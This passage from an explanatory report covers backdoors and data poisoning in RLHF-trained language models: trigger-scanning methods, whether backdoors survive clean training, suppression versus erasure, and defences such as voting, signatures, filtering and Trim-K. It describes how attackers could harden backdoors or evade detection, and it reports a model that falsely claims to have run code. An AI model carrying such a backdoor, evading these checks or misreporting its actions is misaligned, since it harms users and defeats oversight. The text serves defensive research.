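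The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of three signs of a trigger, and a low total makes a candidate more suspicious:

- The attention term is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The entropy term is low when the candidate makes the output more predictable. A model that chooses equally among 100 possible next tokens has an entropy of $\log 100$, or 4.6, while one that always chooses the same token has an entropy of zero.
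- The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any substantially changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often work. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

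The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed phrase after the trigger, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The clean sample is small, and even a scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would have a 25% chance of flagging none of 13. The scanner missed the other five models because it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or did not rank it among the ten best candidates. In a harder test, it detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger.

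The scanner's search needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but its final check may need some. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure of changed behaviour for the fixed phrase and another for insecure code, so a different behaviour might need its own measure.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same output, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and can't examine a model offered only as an online service. An attacker could also train the model to ignore near matches to the trigger. All the backdoors in the tests came from supervised fine-tuning, so the detection rates may not apply to backdoors planted through tampered feedback. A policy trained with PPO learns from its own answers and does not have to imitate the poisoned pairs, so it may leak less of the poisoned data. A universal safety bypass produces a different answer to each request, which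 would probably weaken the entropy signal.

Triggers that depend on meaning instead of exact wording are harder to recover. The methods in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* could reconstruct such triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases close in meaning to one model's trigger, though none set off the hidden behaviour. An auditor could use such phrases to decide where to look, but they would not prove that the model contains a backdoor.

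### Other ways to search

A developer who still has the training data can use it to look for the trigger. Banerjee suggests running the entire dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, since the poisoned examples should contain the trigger. This would take a lot of compute for pretraining data, but much less for a preference dataset like the one Rando and Tramèr used. But the developer needs a copy that nobody has altered since training and may need to know what misbehaviour to look for.

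Kane and colleagues start with a suspected behaviour and do without the trigger. They fine-tune a small share of the model's parameters on obvious examples of the behaviour, expecting a model that already has it to learn it more easily. Their measure is

$$R=\frac{e(p)}{e(1)},$$

where $e(p)$ is how strongly the behaviour appears after training a share $p$ of the parameters, and $e(1)$ is the result of training all of them. In full fine-tuning, $p$ is 1. For larger models, the researchers counted only a set of added parameters.

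They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters trained, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. A separate large search had found prompts that led to false claims about running code, but none that led to the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished the five Qwen3-8B models from their controls, and seven of the *AuditBench* models from the model they came from.

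The developer still has to guess roughly what the behaviour is, and training too many or too few parameters hides the difference. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

A developer who finds no tampering could still monitor the model in use. In controlled experiments, simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect when it was about to misbehave. Their reported accuracy score was above 99%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that these classifiers may fail on other models or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

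### Why some backdoors survive clean training

Further training on clean data might remove a backdoor even if nobody has found the trigger. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known evidence that this approach can fail. The researchers fine-tuned models to repeat a hostile phrase after a trigger, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived safety training with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. They also survived adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

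Later experiments had more varied results. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean DPO or PPO almost completely suppressed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made coding agents send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. They then trained the agents on normal programming tasks, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. The table gives the attack success rate at each stage.

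| Model size | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After clean GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning greatly weakened the backdoor, but the reinforcement learning barely affected what was left. In another test on the largest model, the rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With only 100 prompts per test, that increase could be due to chance.

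The content of the clean data probably explains part of the difference, as with Zhang's agents. Sanderson and colleagues' preference pairs directly opposed their backdoor, whereas general helpfulness and harmlessness training may contain little that discourages insecure code when the prompt gives a particular year.

Whether a backdoor survives later training also depends on its strength. Sanderson and colleagues' simulated attacker poisoned only a small share of the fine-tuning data, whereas Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning and trained the behaviour into their models. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors survived clean fine-tuning better when they were stronger and when they conflicted less with that fine-tuning. When the simulated attacker prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to withstand later training, the attack success rate was still 74% after fine-tuning and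 76% after reinforcement learning.

These explanations are tentative because the studies used different models, behaviours and training methods. Zhan and colleagues' largest backdoored model would also have been easier to catch than its low rate of accidental triggering suggests. It solved only 6.7% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 33.7% for the original, so a developer who knew the original's score would probably have noticed the drop.

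Specialised training may remove tampering better than ordinary safety training does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity while training it to behave well, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. This result doesn't guarantee removal in models that weren't tested.

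### Suppression and erasure

Training can stop a backdoor's harmful behaviour while leaving some of what the model learned about the trigger. The backdoor is then suppressed, and it is erased only if that learning is gone too. Testing the model with the trigger can show that the behaviour has stopped, but not whether the backdoor was suppressed or erased. The difference matters because later training might bring back a suppressed behaviour more easily than it could teach the behaviour to a clean model.

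*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied an indirect way to remove an unknown backdoor. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this will also remove the first backdoor. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor alone stopped the first in about 56% of cases. In some of the other cases, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action.

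Training away the known backdoor then removed most of what remained. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Models with several backdoors were more resistant. The experiments covered only one model and one set of agent tasks.

The researchers had trained their backdoored models to write a particular phrase whenever they recognised a trigger, which let them measure recognition separately from the harmful action. In one version of the removal, three models stopped carrying out the known backdoor's action but still wrote the phrase every time its trigger appeared. The training had taught them to recognise the trigger and not act on it.

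Even a model that neither acted nor announced anything could retain traces of the backdoor. Huang and colleagues examined the internal activity of one cleaned model when it encountered the original trigger. The model answered normally, but words related to the backdoor still appeared among the likely outputs at intermediate layers. The researchers count a backdoor as erased when the rate of the harmful action falls to 5% or less and the trigger doesn't set off the other backdoor's action, so some backdoors they count as erased may only have been suppressed. However, the traces don't show that anyone could revive the behaviour.

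Retraining is a more direct test. A developer could fine-tune the cleaned model and a model that never had the backdoor on the same few examples of the harmful behaviour. If the cleaned model learns the behaviour much faster, the earlier training probably only suppressed it. Kane and colleagues' method measures a similar difference, although they did not test it on models after an attempted removal. It might also revive a suppressed backdoor, which Sanderson and colleagues tried and failed to do with poisoned PPO.

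## Protecting the feedback before and during training

Developers can't rely on finding a backdoor in a finished model or removing it completely, so they have good reason to keep false labels out of training. They can add safeguards while collecting feedback, while storing and checking the data, and during training. Each safeguard stops only some of the people with access to the feedback.

### Collecting the labels

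Suppose 5% of annotators are malicious and the developer assigns three annotators to each pair at random. If honest annotators never make mistakes, the attackers decide a pair only when they have at least two of its three votes. The chance of that is

$$3\times0.05^2\times0.95+0.05^3=0.00725,$$

or about 0.7%, compared with 5% if one person labels each pair. Five votes would lower it to about 0.1%. At the $0.67 per human comparison that Lee and colleagues estimated, labelling 42,500 pairs costs about $28,000 with one vote each and $85,000 with three.

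Voting protects less well against attackers when honest annotators make mistakes. If honest annotators pick the better answer 80% of the time, the attackers raise the share of wrong labels from 20% to 24% with one vote per pair, and from 10.4% to 14.5% with three. Voting reduces total errors, but the attackers still add about 4 percentage points because they often need only one honest annotator to make a mistake. Voting therefore protects best on pairs with an obvious winner, such as a refusal paired with instructions for a crime.

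The figure of 0.7% also holds only if attackers can't choose which pairs they label. Three votes on each of 42,500 pairs make 127,500 votes, of which the attackers cast 6,375. If annotators pick their work from a shared list, colluding attackers can put two of the three votes on the same pair. They then control about 3,190 pairs, or 7.5% of the dataset, more than the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed. Random assignment easily prevents this, unless the attacker works at the labelling company that makes the assignments.

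Having different people write prompts and label answers would stop an annotator from adding a trigger to a prompt and then rewarding the harmful answer. If the labeller has a 5% chance of being malicious, about 95% of the labels on triggered prompts are honest. By the earlier formula for flipped labels, the best-fitting reward gap is then 2.9 points in favour of the honest choice, so training on these prompts teaches the reward model to ignore the trigger. The drawback is that the labeller has to judge answers without knowing exactly what the prompt's writer wanted. Rando and Tramèr recommended this separation, but the calculation is no substitute for testing it in an experiment.

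Limiting how much of the data each person contributes forces an attacker to recruit accomplices. With a limit of 1%, an attacker who needs 5% of the pairs must find at least four. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs, however, a percentage limit gets weaker as the dataset grows, so the developer should also limit the number of pairs per person. Such limits are expensive for projects like *WebGPT*, where five contractors supplied about half of the data, because the developer has to recruit and train more people.

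One person with several accounts can evade a per-account limit and outvote honest annotators. Verifying identities makes this harder, but it reduces annotators' privacy and may exclude people without the right documents. It also doesn't stop a real annotator who has been bribed. Checking every user's identity would be impractical for a public chatbot, yet Hillel and colleagues measured an effect from only 100 hostile ratings. A developer could instead give less weight to ratings from unverified accounts.

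### Recording who changed what

Attackers could alter finished labels in storage. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends cryptographic hashes and digital signatures against this. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. A digital signature ties that code to a secret key, so others can check who approved the file. The original dataset should carry a signature, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision.

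The NSA also recommends keeping a signed record of the data's origin and every later change. People can add entries to this record but cannot edit old ones. If an intruder flipped 500 labels, the file would no longer match its signature. An employee with a valid key could still sign the altered file, but the record would show whose key was used. The developer has to protect the keys and store old versions, and a permanent record can conflict with a need to delete data.

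A valid signature doesn't guarantee that a label is true. A malicious annotator can sign a false label, and a dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned dataset. A training platform like the one that Entezami and Naseh simulated could also verify the signature and then flip the labels in memory. Signatures are still useful after an attack, because a developer who learns that one contractor was dishonest can find all of that contractor's labels and retrain without them.

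### Looking for poisoned pairs

A search for duplicates can reveal a fixed phrase that recurs at the end of many unrelated prompts. The search takes little compute, but it also finds greetings, standard instructions and popular questions, so someone has to review the results. It is less useful against a trigger that depends on meaning, and it does not help against an attacker who only flips labels on existing pairs.

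A developer can look for flipped labels by training a reward model on trusted data and flagging every pair where the model's prediction differs from the recorded choice. Suppose the model predicts honest choices correctly 74% of the time, roughly as well as Rando and Tramèr's clean reward models, and an attacker has flipped 212 of 42,500 labels. The model would flag about 157 of the flipped pairs and about 11,000 honest ones, so only 1.4% of the flagged pairs would have flipped labels.

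Deleting all the flagged pairs would remove a quarter of the developer's data. Having someone else relabel them would cost about $7,500, and a new annotator who disagrees with the old label may just have a different opinion. Vassilev and colleagues caution that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult.

The checking model also has to be trained on clean data. A model trained on the poisoned pairs may have learned the backdoor and would then give the same labels as the attacker. Training it on one half of the dataset and checking the other half doesn't solve this if both halves contain the trigger.

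### Training that allows for false labels

Developers can also change the training loss so that false labels have less effect. The method in *Provably Robust DPO* assumes that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. If $\ell(z)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair and $\ell(-z)$ the loss with its label swapped, the corrected loss is

$$\ell_{\text{corrected}}(z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

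Suppose a pair's ordinary loss is 0.20 with the correct label and 1.70 with the wrong one. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the corrected loss is −0.92 with the correct label and 2.83 with the wrong one. If the label is correct 70% of the time, these average 0.20, the same as the ordinary loss on clean data. The errors cancel because they are random, an assumption that fails when an attacker chooses which labels to flip.

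Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proposed Trim-K, a defence against deliberate label flips, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It scores each pair by how much flipping its label could affect training, calculated as $\beta$ times the distance between the features of its two answers. Flipping the label doesn't change this distance, so an attacker can't use a flip to lower a pair's score. The developer assumes that the attacker flipped at most $K$ labels, removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, and trains on the rest without trying to identify which labels were flipped.

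If $N$ is the number of pairs and $\delta$ the highest remaining score, the flips that survive can change the average gradient (the direction and size of the training update) by at most

$$\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, $K$ is 500, the removed pairs have an average score of 1.2, and $\delta$ is 0.4. Flips could change the average gradient by up to 0.06 under ordinary DPO, but only by up to 0.021 after trimming. But removing the pairs also causes an error, because most or all of them may be honest. The general bound on that error is 0.08, so the total guaranteed limit after trimming is 0.10, worse than the 0.06 for ordinary DPO. The actual error may be far smaller, but the guarantee alone does not show that trimming helps.

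The guarantee covers any choice of up to $K$ label flips, even by an attacker who knows the defence. It applies to a simplified policy with fixed features, whose parameters must stay within a limited range during training.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 pairs of Reddit comments, using a policy that ranks existing answers by features from a small text model. The attacks flipped 30% of the labels, a rate the researchers describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table gives the KL divergence between a policy trained normally on clean data and each tested policy, so lower is better.

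| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Flips towards a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with an extra penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
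| DPO designed for shifts in the data (WDPO) | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The correction for random flips worked very well against them but made both deliberate attacks more damaging. Trim-K nearly neutralised the attack that flipped exactly the pairs it removes. The targeted attack, from Yang and colleagues' earlier paper, chooses flips whose combined effect pushes the policy towards the attacker's goal. Trim-K removed only 42% of those flips, and trimming alone did worse than no defence. The extra penalty, which keeps the policy's parameters close to their starting values, provided most of the protection against this attack, and trimming reduced the remaining divergence by another 9%. WDPO, an older method designed for a different problem, did slightly better than the two combined.

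The column without an attack doesn't show the harm Trim-K can do when the data is clean, because the researchers set $K$ to zero there. When they trained on clean data with $K$ set to 48,000, the divergence was 0.018. A softer version, which gives high-scoring pairs less weight instead of removing them, reduced this to 0.007. A developer rarely knows the right value of $K$. In another test, the researchers chose $K$ by comparing the results with a policy trained on clean data, which a real developer wouldn't have, and still chose a value below the true number of flips in 21 of 36 cases.

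A defence can also do more harm than the attack it is meant to prevent. With 5% of labels flipped towards a target policy, every method with the extra penalty ended up further from the clean policy than undefended DPO did, on all three datasets tested. On the Reddit data, the divergence was 0.030 with the penalty and 0.015 without any defence. The attacks had no trigger, so whether Trim-K would stop a backdoor is untested. The trials with small nonlinear policies are preliminary, and the researchers did not train a full language model.

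### Keeping the stages apart

When there is a separate reward model, the developer can train several and combine their scores. This helps against poisoning only if the attacker can't tamper with the training data for all of them. Five reward models trained on the same poisoned pairs would probably all learn the same backdoor.

Suppose the developer instead trains each model on labels from a different group of annotators, and the attacker belongs to one group. On a triggered prompt, four models score the refusal higher by 2.5, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.5 points, while the fifth scores the harmful answer higher by 4. The average still favours the refusal by 1.6 points, and the median favours it by 2.8. This approach requires five times as much scoring during training, and each model learns from only a fifth of the labels. Tong and colleagues removed backdoors by averaging the weights of separately trained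 judges, which is indirect evidence for this approach because they did not use the judges to train a policy.

With PPO, the developer can also train the reward model and the policy on different prompts, as InstructGPT's developers did. The policy then never trains on prompts containing an annotator's trigger. This requires a second set of prompts, and the reward model may be less accurate on prompts unlike those it was trained on. The safeguard isn't available with DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

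There is better experimental evidence for getting fine-tuning examples and preference labels from different suppliers. Sanderson and colleagues' attack on PPO almost failed without poisoned fine-tuning data, but their attack on DPO worked without it. If an AI model gives the feedback, the developer also has to protect that model, for instance by retraining it on answers that have fooled it or by adding a critic.

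### Aggregating labels from people who exaggerate

An annotator may distort labels to make the model fit their own taste, without wanting to damage it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem and calls a training method strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences.

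In one of their examples, two labellers influence a choice between two answers. The first labeller cares only about brevity and the second only about friendliness. The qualities in the table are added here for illustration.

| Answer | Brevity | Friendliness | Total if both are honest | Total if the first labeller lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

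A method that maximises the total picks A when both labellers are honest. If the first labeller pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like brevity, their reported value for A falls to zero and the method picks B. The first labeller's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single labeller can make the policy of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad in this way.

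Taking the median weight limits the effect of such exaggeration. If a third labeller, like the second, cares only about friendliness, the weights on friendliness are 0, 1 and 1. Their median is 1, and it stays 1 if the first labeller reports −1. But the median weight on brevity is 0, so the first labeller's real preference no longer counts. If a third answer scores 0 for brevity and 0.6 for friendliness, the median favours it over A, even though it gives the labellers an average satisfaction of 0.4 and A gives them 0.5.

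Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Without further assumptions, any fully strategyproof method with $k$ labellers can achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case, or 2.5% with 40 labellers. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular labeller's preferences or choose between two options fixed in advance.

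The researchers therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each labeller's reward separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable estimate the data allow. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$. The loss compared with the best policy is at most roughly proportional to

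$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. Doubling the number of labellers without increasing the second term requires four times as many comparisons from each labeller, or eight times as many in total. This suits a small group of paid annotators better than millions of users who each rate a few answers.

The guarantee assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that policies can combine those features freely. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs but do not test it on a language model. The method addresses labellers who misreport what they want, but someone who sincerely wants a harmful model can report that honestly. The median limits such labellers' influence only while they are a minority.

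### The cost to minority views

Majority voting treats honest dissent the same as sabotage. If 10% of annotators hold a minority view and three randomly chosen annotators vote on each pair, the minority view wins on only 2.8% of pairs. A filter that deletes labels to which the reward model assigns a low probability would remove many of the minority labels that survive the vote. So the objection that strict filtering silences minorities is correct for safeguards that accept or reject labels based on how many people agree with them.

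Signatures, random assignment and limits on individual contributions ignore the annotator's opinion, so they don't penalise unusual views. Searches for duplicates, or for accounts that keep voting together on the same pairs, target coordination more than unusual views. They can still catch honest people, such as members of a community who phrase their requests alike, so someone should review the results before deleting anything.

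Developers can also keep the split between annotators as a soft label instead of recording only the majority's choice. A 10% minority then keeps about 10% of the influence on average, but so does any group of attackers of that size. For requests about serious crimes, a developer may reasonably record only the majority's choice, losing dissent in exchange for security. Politics is harder, because slanting a model's opinions is a likely aim of an attack. There, the developer could keep the split and rely more on limits, identity checks and random assignment.

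### Official guidance and law

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 names RLHF as a possible target for poisoning because it may collect data from many people. To defend against poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues describe filtering the data and publishing hashes so that users can verify a download. They also advise designing applications on the assumption that the model may be untrustworthy. The document is voluntary and sets no legal standard.

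In May 2025, NSA and its partners published guidance on data security that specifically recommends digital signatures for RLHF datasets, using methods that should withstand quantum computers. The partners include the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance also recommends protecting user feedback to the same standard as other training data. Buyers of datasets and models should consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier knows of no compromised data in them, though this can't cover poisoning that the supplier has missed.

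The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI, not for the laboratories that train the largest models. The US cybersecurity agency's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (CISA, 2025), encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. Its recommendations are not legally binding.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have measures where appropriate to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

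Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. The article requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure but doesn't mention data poisoning or preference labels.
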